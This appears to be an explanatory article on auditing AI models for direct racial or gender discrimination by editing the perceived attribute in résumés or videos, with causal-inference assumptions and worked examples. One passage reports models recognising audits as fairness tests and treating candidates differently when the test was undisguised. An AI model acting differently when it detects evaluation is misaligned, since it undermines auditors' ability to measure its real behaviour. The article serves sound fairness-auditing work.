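# Auditing a model for direct discrimination by changing the attribute it perceives

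## What the audit tests and why it changes perception

An audit for direct discrimination tests whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of an attribute such as race, sex or age. To test a computer model, an auditor can edit a résumé, photograph or video so that the model perceives the person in it as a member of a different group, then compare the model's decisions on the two versions. The method grew out of experiments that researchers and civil-rights groups ran on landlords, car dealers and employers, and it shares most of their logic.

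Suppose a company asks job applicants to record their answers to a set of questions. A model takes in the picture and sound of each recording together and returns a score from 0 to 100. The company invites the high scorers to meet a manager. An auditor suspects that the model gives a lower score when it perceives an applicant as Black than when it perceives the same applicant as White. The model learned its scoring from past interviews, so it has no written rule about race that the auditor could look up, and the auditor has to use the scores to find out.

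### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is direct when the attribute itself changes the decision. A US appeals court gave a clear hypothetical example in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996, full text on FindLaw). An employer ranks its staff every year and keeps White workers who are in the top half, but Black workers only if they are in the top quarter. A Black employee at the 60th percentile therefore loses a job that a White employee with the same ranking would keep.

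The court also gave a general test for such cases: would the employer have made the same decision if this worker had belonged to another race and "everything else had remained the same"? Lawyers call this a but-for test, and *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) points out that it closely matches what statisticians mean by a causal effect. In that case, a White supervisor had fired Cathy Carson, who was also White, and another White employee had taken her place. She argued that the company should have dismissed a Black co-worker instead, and she lost. According to Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), legal scholars do not consider the decision major. It matters for audits because Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation, built his definition of a direct effect on it.

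Indirect discrimination works through a feature that looks neutral. In redlining, the usual example, a lender refuses loans in certain zip codes. Because Black and White families tend to live in different zip codes, the lender turns away many Black applicants without looking at anyone's race. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) describes direct discrimination as the influence that runs straight from race to the loan decision, and indirect discrimination as the influence that passes through other attributes, such as zip code.

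An audit that edits the perceived attribute tests only for direct discrimination. Suppose the interview model gives lower scores to people with long career gaps. That may well hurt women more than men, but the model could still give a recording the same score whether it perceives the speaker as a woman or a man. The audit would then correctly find no direct discrimination, but it would miss any disparity caused by the career-gap penalty.

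### Why average scores cannot settle it

The easiest check would be to compare a year's average scores for Black and White applicants, but a gap could come from the model's response to race, from differences in experience or webcam quality, or from some mixture of these.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard warning against inferring direct discrimination from unequal outcomes. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) retells the case. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to the more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department they did slightly better than men. Some invented figures show how such a gap can arise even if no department considers sex. One department admits 60 percent of its applicants and another admits 20 percent. If 80 out of 100 men but only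 20 out of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, then 52 men and 28 women get in.

Averages can also hide discrimination. If Black applicants happen to give better answers and the model deducts points for race, the two effects can cancel out and leave both groups with the same average score.

Adjusting for qualifications, as the Berkeley analysts adjusted for department, helps when the auditor can list and measure everything that matters, which is hard to do for a video recording. Kilbertus and colleagues proved a more general limit using two causal arrangements that can produce exactly the same statistics for attribute, features, true outcome and prediction. In one, the attribute influences the prediction only through a feature that counts as a legitimate reason. In the other, it also influences the prediction by another route. No criterion that uses only those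 statistics can tell the two apart. The proof requires a kind of coincidence in the probabilities, but they argue that such coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors.

### Potential outcomes

Ideally, we would separate the explanations by changing the attribute and seeing what happens to the decision. Statisticians describe this with potential outcomes. In principle, each applicant has one score that the model would give if the applicant were White and another that it would give if the applicant were Black. The effect of race on that applicant's score is the difference between the two, but we can only ever observe one of them. The statistician Donald Rubin described this as a missing-data problem in which half the data are always missing.

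The National Academies' *Causal Inference and the Assessment of Racial Discrimination* illustrates the point with Dr. Seuss's children's book *The Sneetches*, in which creatures with stars on their bellies enjoy privileges that the others lack. A machine in the story can add or remove a star, so anyone could compare how others treat the same Sneetch before and after the change and learn how much the star affects its treatment.

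Researchers usually estimate a treatment's effect by assigning it at random. In a drug trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and the difference in their results estimates the drug's average effect. But researchers can't randomly assign an applicant's race. *Potential Outcomes And Causal Effects of Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner, 2007) describes both this problem and a second one. Race and sex are fixed at birth, so nearly everything a researcher could measure about a person comes afterwards. Schooling, work history and manner of speaking may all be partly consequences of race. Holding them constant removes some of the effect of race, but if they vary, the people being compared differ in more than race.

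In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) discusses an imaginary intervention on a fetus's genes that would change the future child's race. Even if that made sense, we would learn little from it about whether an employer discriminated against a candidate last week, because a person who had lived a whole life as a member of another race would probably never have applied for that job.

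### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying the decision-maker's perception of a person's race instead of the person's actual race. This perception can change even when the person does not. For example, an employer may perceive an applicant's race differently if the application carries a different name. The perception begins when the decision-maker first registers the person's race, perhaps on opening the file. The person's schooling and work history are already set by then, so the researcher can hold them fixed without removing any part of the effect of perceived race.

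The relevant moment of perception depends on whose decision is under study. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers a criminal case in which a police officer decides whether to make an arrest and a prosecutor later decides whether to bring charges. The arrest happens after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. A study of the prosecutor can therefore take the arrest as given, even if the officer discriminated.

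In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 blog post, Greiner acknowledged that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for whatever happened before the moment of perception. We are often willing to excuse an employer, since the employer did not run the applicant's school. Greiner was less willing to excuse a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students show less interest in them, since earlier stereotyping may have shaped that interest. The approach also needs an identifiable decision-maker, so another post in the series, *Causation and Manipulation, V*, says it cannot be used to study the effect of gender on salaries nationwide.

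Weinberger objects that perception cannot simply take the place of race. Race may affect hiring through two routes: earlier discrimination may have kept a candidate from gaining qualifications, and the employer may react to the candidate's race today. The employer's perception belongs to the second route and has nothing to do with the first. This is correct, and it marks the limits of what an audit of this kind can claim. For the interview model, which is one identifiable decision-maker producing one score from one recording, the second route is the whole subject. (Other scholars doubt that race can mean anything apart from the traits society attaches to it, which bears on the choice of effect to estimate.)

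### Correspondence experiments

Researchers were changing perceptions long before this theory existed. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the practice to American civic organisations of the 1940s and 1950s, and then to large housing audits in the 1970s that sent people in person to look for homes. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a later study in which 38 testers visited about 150 car dealerships. The testers dressed alike, drove similar rented cars and followed a script, but Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than White men.

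Two testers are never quite alike, however hard researchers train them, and testers who know the purpose of a study may act differently because of it. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid both problems by sending decision-makers fictitious written applications and varying only a cue, the part of the application that signals the attribute.

In the best-known audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They used the applicant's name to signal race. They picked names that Massachusetts birth certificates showed to be much more common among one racial group than the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people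 did not identify as African-American.

Each advertisement usually received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé in each pair, chosen at random, carried an African-American name, and the other carried a White name. Employers called back for 9.65 percent of the 2,435 résumés with White names and 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with African-American names. A White name therefore brought 50 percent more callbacks, about the same increase as eight extra years of experience. Because the names were assigned at random, differences between the résumés cannot explain the gap.

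The gap also depended on the quality of the résumé. It was 2.3 percentage points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, because better credentials helped applicants with White names much more. In a model audit, the effect of a perceived attribute can likewise vary with the rest of the application.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they had tested how employers respond to racially distinctive names. Some employers may not have noticed the name, and some may have taken it as a sign of social class, although the researchers found little relationship between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name.

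### When the decision-maker is a model

Auditors have since applied the design to language models, with mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several of these audits. In one, which used 42 prompt templates, models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority, and the least favourable advice about Black women. In another, Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

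In an audit, the perceived attribute is the value of race, sex or age that the model reads from its input, in the sense that its decision can respond to that value. Calling this perception does not imply that the model has experience or awareness. The interview model does not need a component that labels applicants by race. It perceives race if the cues for race in a recording shift its internal calculations and the score can change as a result.

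In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, four models had to state the race suggested by each name in a set, and they gave the intended answer every time. This is good evidence that the models can recognize the race a name suggests, but weaker evidence about their decisions. They saw the names in isolation, and a model that can name a person's race when asked may not use it when scoring an application.

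The larger difference from a human subject is that an auditor can show the same model both versions of one item. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this with employers, who would have become suspicious if they had received the same résumé under two names. They compared different résumés instead, so they could estimate only an average effect across many of them.

Pearl's definition shows why this matters. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, turns the court's question into a formula. Let X be the attribute, Y the decision and Z everything else that X might influence, such as qualifications. Write x\* for the attribute's original value and x for the changed one. The average direct effect is then

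E[Y(x, Z(x\*))] − E[Y(x\*)],

where E stands for an average over cases. The second term is the ordinary decision under the original value. The first is the decision with the attribute changed and everything else left as it was under the original value. Pearl notes that estimating this in people would generally require testing the same individuals twice, which is rarely feasible, so researchers need extra assumptions instead.

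An auditor can easily test a model twice on the same recording, because the recording is a file and everything except the attribute can be copied. The model can score the first version, then score the second with no memory of the first. If its scores vary between runs, the auditor can repeat each test and take the average. This gives both potential outcomes for the same item, as with the Sneetches, provided that the edit changes the intended attribute and nothing else. Software can come close to this even in video. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) describes computer-generated videos in which the actor's skin tone changes while the action, clothing, surroundings and camera position stay the same.

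### The causal graph

The set-up can be drawn as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. For the interview model there are two chains:

attribute → cue → perceived attribute → decision

attribute → other inputs → decision

The applicant's race can affect the score through two causal chains. In the first, race influences how the applicant looks and sounds on the recording, and the model perceives a race from these cues, correctly or not. That perception may then shift the score. In the second, race has influenced the applicant's life, perhaps including the schooling and work experience that come up in the answers, and these also affect the score. Direct discrimination can arise only in the last step of the first chain, where the perceived race affects the score, while indirect discrimination occurs through the second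 chain.

The auditor starts from one recording, the base item, and edits the cue. This cuts the arrow between attribute and cue, because the face on the screen now depends on the auditor's choice rather than the applicant's race. Weinberger points out that the edit destroys the real connection between the cue and the person's race, yet the experiment works only because the decision-maker still treats the cue as reliable. The answers and work history stay the same, so any change in the score should have come through the perceived attribute.

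That "should" assumes the diagram is right to leave out three arrows. The first would go from the cue straight to the decision, and would be needed if the model simply scored brighter images higher. The second would go from the editing software to the other inputs, because software that alters a face may also blur the background. The third would go from the cue to what the model infers about other traits. In *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) gives the example of a prosecutor who sees the name DeShawn or Connor in a file and may infer a neighbourhood and a criminal record as well as a race. A model could do the same with a face or a voice.

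## The assumptions that link an edit to a direct effect

When an auditor scores two versions of a recording, the difference between the scores is the effect of the edit. The auditor wants to measure the effect of the perceived attribute, which equals the effect of the edit only under certain assumptions. Some of these rule out the three arrows that the causal graph omits. Others concern how the auditor runs the comparison and how the edit affects the model's perception of a person.

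### The decision as a formula

Leavitt supplies a compact notation. Take one interview recording and let w stand for the cue, with w = 0 for the version that shows a White applicant and w = 1 for the version that shows a Black applicant. Let z(w) be the race that the model reads from version w, again with 0 for White and 1 for Black. Let v(w) be everything else it reads about the applicant, such as age, education and confidence. The score of version w is then

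y(z(w), v(w)).

The auditor controls only w. The model's processing of the recording determines z and v, so both, like the score, are potential outcomes of the edit. Leavitt devised the notation for people such as prosecutors and voters, but it suits a model well. A model's inputs cause its predictions even if the model has learned nothing true about causes in the world, as Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra point out in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022).

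For one recording, the effect of the edit is

y(z(1), v(1)) − y(z(0), v(0)),

while the direct effect of perceived race is

y(1, v) − y(0, v),

where race changes from White to Black and v has the same value in both terms.

An edit does not always change the perceived attribute. Leavitt sorts cases by how perceived race responds to the cue, using terms from clinical trials. In a trial, a complier is a patient who takes whichever treatment the researchers assign.

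| Reading of the White version | Reading of the Black version | Leavitt's term | Name used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | complier | moved clip |
| Black | Black | always-taker | unmoved clip |
| White | White | never-taker | unmoved clip |
| Black | White | defier | reversed clip |

The change in score measures the effect of perceived race going from White to Black only in moved clips. In reversed clips, it measures the same effect with the opposite sign, and in unmoved clips, it doesn't measure any effect of perceived race.

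### Comparable versions

The auditor needs either both versions of every clip or a random choice of which version the model scores. With pairs, the audit's basic result is the average over all N clips of

y(z(1), v(1)) − y(z(0), v(0)).

Random assignment requires every clip to have the same probability of w = 1, so that the clips in the two groups differ only by chance.

Studies of people have to rely on randomization because even the same decision-maker changes slightly between decisions. Leavitt gives examples for a prosecutor: the docket fills up towards the end of a term, attention flags during the day, and a high-profile case may come up between two decisions. A model whose weights stay the same has none of these problems. But the vendor may update it between the two runs, and then the comparison mixes the effects of the edit and the update. Missing files can also distort the comparison.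 If the editing software fails on 50 of the Black versions and the auditor keeps the matching White versions in the average, the two means are no longer taken over the same applicants.

### One answer must not affect another

Each clip's score may depend on its own cue and on nobody else's. If w₁ to w_N are the cues of all the clips in the audit, then for every clip i

yᵢ(w₁, …, w_N) = yᵢ(wᵢ),

and the same must hold for the readings z and v.

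Suppose the interview model rescales every batch of recordings so that the average score is 60. If the auditor submits all the White versions in one batch and all the Black versions in another, both batches average 60, and even a large penalty for perceived race disappears from the difference in average scores.

Showing a model several applicants in one prompt also causes problems. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effects in their audit of names, but the order of the candidates did change the models' verdicts. The models also tended to give tied verdicts to candidates with identical files, but never did so when the researchers disguised the match. Asked an open-ended question about what they were looking at, the models called the undisguised material a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time, even when the attribute that varied was irrelevant.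 Vohra and Ravikiran could not tell whether the ties came from the identical content or from the recognizable test, because the two always occurred together, but in either case a candidate's result depended on who else was in the prompt.

The remedy is to score each version alone, in a fresh session. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give similar advice to researchers who use language models to produce texts for experiments. They recommend avoiding models with memory and not processing the texts in batches, which can create unknown correlations between them.

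### The reading moves, and never in reverse

The edit must move the perceived attribute in the intended direction on at least one clip and must not move it the other way on any:

z(1) ≥ z(0) for every clip, and z(1) > z(0) for at least one.

Leavitt argues that reversals are unlikely with names. A reader who took Connor for a Black man's name would presumably read DeShawn as Black too. Swapping the names would then leave the perceived race unchanged, which the assumption allows. Only a reader who took Connor for Black and DeShawn for White would violate it.

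Video leaves more room for conflict, because a model can infer race from several cues at once and the edit may change only some of them. People also combine cues when they judge race. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (St'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeisser, 2026) found that the race employers ascribed to workers differed from the workers' own identification in over 20 percent of cases. Among workers with the same skin tone, employers were substantially more likely to perceive university graduates as White.

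In an experiment that Leavitt reanalysed, Hispanic adults heard a recorded campaign speech by a politician. A written introduction gave the politician either a White or a Latino name and label. When the speech was in English, the Latino name and label raised the share who perceived the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points. Speech that included Spanish weakened the cue. When the candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35 percent of listeners perceived the White candidate as Hispanic, compared with 8 percent for the English speech. When the candidate spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35 percent perceived the Latino candidate as White, compared with 6 percent for the English speech. If an auditor edits the face in an interview but not the voice, the voice may well weaken the edit in the same way.

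In these cases the reading failed to change, and the experiment could not reveal reversals because each person heard only one version. In a model audit, reversals could occur on clips with poor lighting or an ambiguous face, where a small change in the image changes the reading unpredictably. If the model's answers vary between runs, some apparent reversals will also occur by chance, so the auditor should repeat the reading before counting them.

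### Perception sufficiency

The edit may affect the score only through what the model reads about the person. In symbols,

if z(1) = z(0) and v(1) = v(0), then y(z(1), v(1)) = y(z(0), v(0)) and no other route from w to y exists.

The assumption is that the model gives both versions the same score if it perceives the applicant the same way in each. Leavitt's example of a violation is an aesthetic or emotional reaction to the cue, regardless of what the decision-maker infers from it. The familiarity of a name can have a similar effect. *AgentFairBench* notes that an applicant may be judged differently because their name is hard to process, regardless of the group it suggests. A model would also violate the assumption if it scored brighter images higher while perceiving the applicant the same way.

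How strong this assumption is depends on what v includes, which Leavitt leaves to the researcher. If v included every pixel in the file, perception sufficiency would hold automatically for any model that always gives the same score to the same file, but v would change with every edit. The assumption is useful only if v is limited to what the model perceives about the person. Perception sufficiency then fails if a blurred background lowers the score without changing v. If the model instead takes the blur as a sign that the applicant is poor or careless, v has changed.

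### Everything else stays fixed

To estimate the all-else-equal effect, the auditor needs the edit to leave the model's other readings unchanged on the moved clips:

v(1) = v(0).

The idea is older than audits of language models. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, called a version of it information equivalence. They showed that people often update several beliefs when an experiment tells them about one attribute. For instance, respondents who are told that an imaginary country is a democracy also change their beliefs about where it is.

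Names can signal social status as well as race to language models, but the strength of that signal varies by model. The four models in *AgentFairBench* all inferred race from the names as intended, but one associated 93 percent of the Black-coded names with lower status, while a Qwen model did so for none of them. Changing the names could therefore come close to changing only perceived race for one model, but also change perceived class considerably for another.

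When v does move, the edit's effect on a moved clip exceeds the all-else-equal effect by

y(1, v(1)) − y(1, v(0)),

which is the change in score that comes from the other readings alone. This term is large only if the readings change and the score responds to them. A model that associates a name with low status may still ignore status when it decides, and the title of *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) states just that result. So evidence that a cue shifts perceived class is a reason for caution, but it does not show how much of the score change comes from class.

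One way to check these assumptions is to signal the same attribute with several cues. If two cues each changed the perceived race in every clip and changed nothing else, they should produce the same effect. But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that models' responses to different groups under one kind of cue were more alike than their responses to the same group under different kinds of cue. Dialect differed most from the other cues. Some of the disagreement could arise because some cues changed the perceived group more often than others, but it is unlikely that every cue changed only the perceived group.

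The order in which a decision-maker forms its impressions also matters. If the model first reads an applicant as Black and then infers a poorer neighbourhood, Leavitt counts the inference as part of the effect of perceived race, so the all-else-equal effect does not have to exclude it. The problem arises when the cue suggests the neighbourhood directly, alongside race. Leavitt doubts that anyone could tell these two orders apart in a person, because the steps take place inside the respondent's head. In a model, an auditor with access to the internal calculations can at least intervene on them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adds a pattern associated with gender or race to a model's internal activity, which amplifies the attribute without changing the input.

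If v changes, an audit can still estimate a real effect of perceived race, but not the direct effect. An auditor might choose to estimate one of several other effects, including the within-race effect.

### Separability

All of this presupposes that an edit can change the attribute without changing other features of the file that matter to the decision. Imai and Nakamura call this separability. They write the outcome as y(t, u), where t is the feature of interest as it appears in the text and u stands for all the other features that influence the outcome. Neither t nor u may be a fixed function of the other. One consequence is that

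Pr(t | u) > 0 for both values of t,

so that both values of the attribute remain possible whatever the other features are.

They illustrate the condition with two small collections of sentences. In one, t records whether a sentence contains a male pronoun, and u records whether it mentions a lawyer or a doctor. The two are correlated, because two-thirds of the sentences about lawyers and doctors have a male pronoun and only one-third of the others do. Separability still holds, because "He is a lawyer" can become "She is a lawyer" without any other change. Correlation in the original sentences therefore does not prevent an edit.

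In the other collection, t records whether a person has the title "Mr." and u records whether the sentence contains a male pronoun. Changing "Mrs. Park loves her children" to "Mr. Park" also requires "his children", so u changes with t. No grammatical edit of that sentence can isolate the title. (An auditor who cares about perceived gender, and has no special interest in titles, can solve the problem by treating the title and the pronoun as a single cue.)

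Interviews contain harder cases. Suppose an applicant talks for a minute about being the only Black engineer on a team. If the auditor changes only the face, it will no longer match what the applicant says. Changing the words as well would alter the answer the model is supposed to score. It is sensible to leave such clips out and say that the result does not cover them.

Attributes that usually occur together can often be separated in an image. In *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) studied more than 9,000 protest photographs. People rated the night-time scenes as more violent, but those scenes were also more likely to show fire, smoke and police. A night scene can be changed to a day scene without altering its violent content, so Imai and Nakamura expected darkness itself to have only a small effect on the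 ratings. When they adjusted for the other content of the pictures, the estimated effect fell by more than half.

Even an edit that changes only the intended attribute can produce an unusual combination of features. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes edits that change only the face, so a woman's face can end up on a body whose shape, pose and clothes signal a man. To see whether this mattered, the study separated the images in which the new face matched the gender of the original photograph from those in which it did not. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) imagines an in-person version of the problem, in which a male and a female actor both attend job interviews in makeup and skirts. Only gender differs, but this probably isn't the comparison anyone had in mind. Whether clothing should change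 along with gender depends on which effect the audit is meant to measure.

Separability means that a suitable edit exists, but the editing tool may still fail to make it. Imai and Nakamura warn that a language model learns which words go together in real texts, so when instructed to change one concept, it may also change correlated ones.

### Dividing by uptake

With these pieces in place, we can work out the effect of perceived race on the moved clips. Suppose that there are N clips, of which M are moved and none are reversed. The sum of all the score changes is the sum over the moved clips plus the sum over the unmoved clips. If the unmoved clips contribute nothing, then

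sum of all score changes = M × average effect among moved clips.

Dividing both sides by N gives

average effect of the edit = (M / N) × average effect among moved clips.

M / N is the uptake, so

average effect among moved clips = average effect of the edit / uptake.

The claim that unmoved clips contribute nothing needs defending. Leavitt further assumes that any clip with z(1) = z(0) also has v(1) = v(0), so by perception sufficiency its score does not change. This assumption is strong. With names, it means that a reader who takes Lakisha Washington and Emily Walsh to be of the same race must pick up none of the other associations that the names carry, such as class. A model that misses the racial signal in a name could easily still detect that the name is unusual.

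The assumption does not restrict the moved clips. Earlier writers, including Dafoe and colleagues, required the cue to leave the other perceptions fixed for everyone. Leavitt proves that if v stays fixed on the unmoved clips, the ratio equals the average effect among the moved clips, and that if v also stays fixed on the moved clips, this average is the all-else-equal effect. An auditor who is willing to let perceived class change with perceived race needs only the condition on the unmoved clips.

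The result applies to the moved clips and may not extend to the rest. The moved clips may be those in which face, voice and background already agreed, or those with good lighting, and a model might treat them differently from the others.

Even if the auditor does not know the uptake, the average effect of the edit has the right sign under the same assumptions. It is no larger in size than the effect among the moved clips, but it may be much smaller. In *Improving Compliance in Experimental Studies of Discrimination*, Kaufman, Celaya and Grumbach (2026) found that names conveyed the intended race as little as 33 percent of the time, and that adding pictures and suitable résumé items raised the average to 95 percent. In their simulations, missed signals shrank the estimated effects of race by as much as 85 percent. A small effect can therefore mean that the decision-makers did not discriminate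 or that they missed the signal, and Kaufman and colleagues stress that the usual experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

Something similar seems to happen in language models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* compared the bias measured by changing gender inside a model with the bias measured by changing only the input. The input-based estimates rose towards the internal ones when the input contained strong implicit cues of gender, as we would expect if weak cues have no effect on many items.

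### The link to instrumental variables

The ratio is an instrumental-variable estimate. An instrument shifts a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Here the cue is the instrument and the perceived attribute is the treatment. The auditor needs an instrument because directly comparing clips the model perceives as Black with those it perceives as White would be misleading. If the model resembles the employers that St'Anna and colleagues studied, its perception of race depends partly on education, which may also affect the score directly.

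Imai and Nakamura derive much the same ratio for features that readers perceive differently. Their example is military experience in politicians' biographies, since voters may disagree about what counts as a military background. Write t for the feature that is actually in the text and p for what the reader perceives. They make two assumptions, both with the other features u held constant. Adding the feature must never make a reader less likely to perceive it, which is the rule against reversals. The feature must also affect the outcome only through the reader's perception of it:

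y(p, t = 1, u) = y(p, t = 0, u).

This is the exclusion restriction. Under these conditions, the effect of p on the outcome among readers whose perception follows the text equals the effect of t on the outcome divided by the effect of t on p, after adjusting for u. Imai and Nakamura adjust for u with a neural network because their biographies differ in many ways. An auditor with a well-made pair of versions can skip this adjustment because u is the same in both.

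When Imai and Nakamura deliberately defined the feature of interest and a confounding feature with overlapping sets of keywords, every method they tried performed poorly, including their own. On real survey data, their method estimated that military experience raised a politician's rating by about 5 points out of 100. One older method estimated 46 points, which they consider unreasonably large, and its diagnostics showed almost no overlap between biographies with and without military experience.

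The exclusion restriction is stricter than Leavitt's conditions. If a name changes both perceived race and perceived class, and class affects the score, the restriction fails because the name affects the score by a route other than perceived race. Leavitt would accept the same case, provided it occurred on a moved clip, but would say that the audit had estimated a different effect of race. The disagreement is over how to describe the treatment. In a drug trial the treatment is a single thing, so knowing that a patient took the drug fully specifies it. But perceiving an applicant involves many readings at once, so we can know that perceived race changed without knowing whether the others did.

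Imai and Nakamura concede that the restriction may sometimes not be credible, because a feature can influence readers who do not notice it. Similarly, a model might give the same answer about race for both versions of a clip even though the difference changes its score. Measured uptake would then be too low, and dividing by it would exaggerate the effect. Imai and Nakamura also warn that asking people about a feature before they give their judgement can draw attention to it and change the judgement. With a model, the auditor can avoid this by asking for the reading and the score in separate sessions.

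### A worked example

Suppose that the auditor of the interview model has 1,000 clips, each in a White and a Black version. The mean score is 62.0 for the White versions and 60.4 for the Black versions. The edit moves the model's reading of race on 800 clips, so uptake is 80 percent, and there are no reversals. The average effect of the edit is

60.4 − 62.0 = −1.6 points,

and the effect among the moved clips is

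−1.6 / 0.8 = −2.0 points.

Across the audit, the scores fell by a total of 1,600 points. If the 200 unmoved clips contributed nothing to that drop, the other 800 fell by an average of two points each.

Now suppose that the editing software also blurred every clip in the Black version, and that the blur alone costs 0.5 points. Of the 1.6-point difference, only 1.1 points come from perceived race. The true effect among the moved clips is

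−1.1 / 0.8 = −1.375 points.

The auditor who reports −2.0 is wrong by 0.625 points, more than the 0.5 points by which the blur lowered each score. Dividing by uptake magnifies the error because the numerator includes the blur's effect on all 1,000 clips, but the calculation attributes the whole loss to 800 of them. In general, an off-target change that shifts every score by b points adds b / uptake to the estimate. If uptake were only 33 percent, the lowest figure Kaufman and colleagues found for names, the same half-point blur would cause an error of about 1.5 points. Low uptake also makes the ratio less precise, because a small mistake in the denominator then changes the result a lot.

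A paired audit lets the auditor notice the problem. In a study of people, each participant sees only one cue, so researchers can't tell whose perception the other cue would have changed, which is why they need the ratio. With a model, the auditor can get a reading for both versions of every clip and separate the clips whose reading of race moved from those whose reading did not. The scores of the unmoved clips would not change on average without the blur, but with it they fall by 0.5 points. The scores of the moved clips fall by an average of 1.875 points, which still includes the effect of the blur but, unlike the ratio, does not magnify it. This approach depends on the readings reflecting what the scoring process used.

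Reversals distort the ratio in another way. Suppose there is no blur, but the edit moves 850 clips as intended and 50 in reverse. Perceived race costs 1 point on the 850 and 5 points on the 50. On the reversed clips the edit raises the score by 5, so the average effect of the edit is

(−850 + 250) / 1,000 = −0.6 points.

The edit raises the share of clips that the model reads as Black by 85 − 5 = 80 percentage points. Dividing by this net increase gives −0.75, but the effect among the moved clips is −1. If perceived race had the same effect on every clip, the reversals would cancel out of the ratio.

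### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | In symbols | What breaks it | Can the auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable versions | Both versions of each clip, or random w | A model update between runs; missing versions | Largely a matter of design; file and version records can confirm it |
| One answer does not affect another | yᵢ depends only on wᵢ | Shared prompts, memory, rescaled batches | Yes, by rescoring clips alone and in a new order |
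| No reversals | z(1) ≥ z(0) | Ambiguous faces; unstable readings | Yes, with reliable readings of both versions |
| Perception sufficiency | Same z and v, same score | Brightness, blur, names that are hard to process | Partly; a null edit can expose the tool's influence, but other direct routes may remain |
| Unmoved clips contribute nothing | If z(1) = z(0), the score does not change | Blur on every clip; a name that changes only perceived class | Partly; their average score change should be near zero, but opposite changes can cancel |
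| Everything else stays fixed (for the all-else-equal effect) | v(1) = v(0) on moved clips | A name or voice that also signals class | Partly, for traits the auditor thinks to measure |
| Separability | t can change while u stays the same | Titles that force new pronouns; answers that mention race | Partly, by attempting the edit and comparing the versions |

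## Choosing which effect to estimate

To find out whether being Muslim hurts job applicants in France, Adida, Laitin and Valfort compared employers' responses to two applicants of Senegalese origin, one apparently Muslim and the other apparently Christian. Fewer employers responded positively to the Muslim applicant. But Leavitt notes that public debate in France is mostly about a different comparison, between Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin. The researchers held origin fixed to isolate religion, so neither applicant was typical of the groups in that debate.

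The auditor of the interview model faces the same choice. "The effect of perceived race" could mean the effect of changing race alone, or of changing race together with the accent, neighbourhood or work record that often goes with it. These are different quantities, and the auditor cannot decide which one to report by collecting more data.

### Three effects from one table

Suppose the model also reads whether an applicant lives in a rich or a poor neighbourhood and whether their work record is steady or has long gaps. The invented scores below are averages over all the clips in an audit. The last two columns show how common each combination is among White and Black applicants.

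| Neighbourhood | Work record | Score if read as White | Score if read as Black | Share of White applicants | Share of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Steady | 70 | 68 | 60% | 15% |
| Poor | Steady | 66 | 64 | 20% | 45% |
| Rich | Gaps | 60 | 56 | 15% | 10% |
| Poor | Gaps | 56 | 52 | 5% | 30% |

Leavitt builds every effect of race from the same piece, a difference between two scores for one clip i:

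yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v′).

Here v stands for the other traits on the Black side and v′ for those on the White side. The effects differ in whether v and v′ must match and in how much weight each combination gets.

The all-else-equal effect requires them to match:

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_v [yᵢ(1, v) − yᵢ(0, v)] ρ(v),

where ρ(v) is a weight that is the same for both races. If equal numbers of Black and White people apply, a natural choice for ρ is the average of the last two columns. Steady records then get 70 percent of the weight and records with gaps get 30 percent. Perceived race costs 2 points when the record is steady and 4 when it has gaps, so the effect is

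0.7 × (−2) + 0.3 × (−4) = −2.6 points.

For the within-race effect, each race gets its own weights, q₁ for Black applicants and q₀ for White applicants:

(1/N) Σ_i [Σ_v yᵢ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ_v yᵢ(0, v) q₀(v)].

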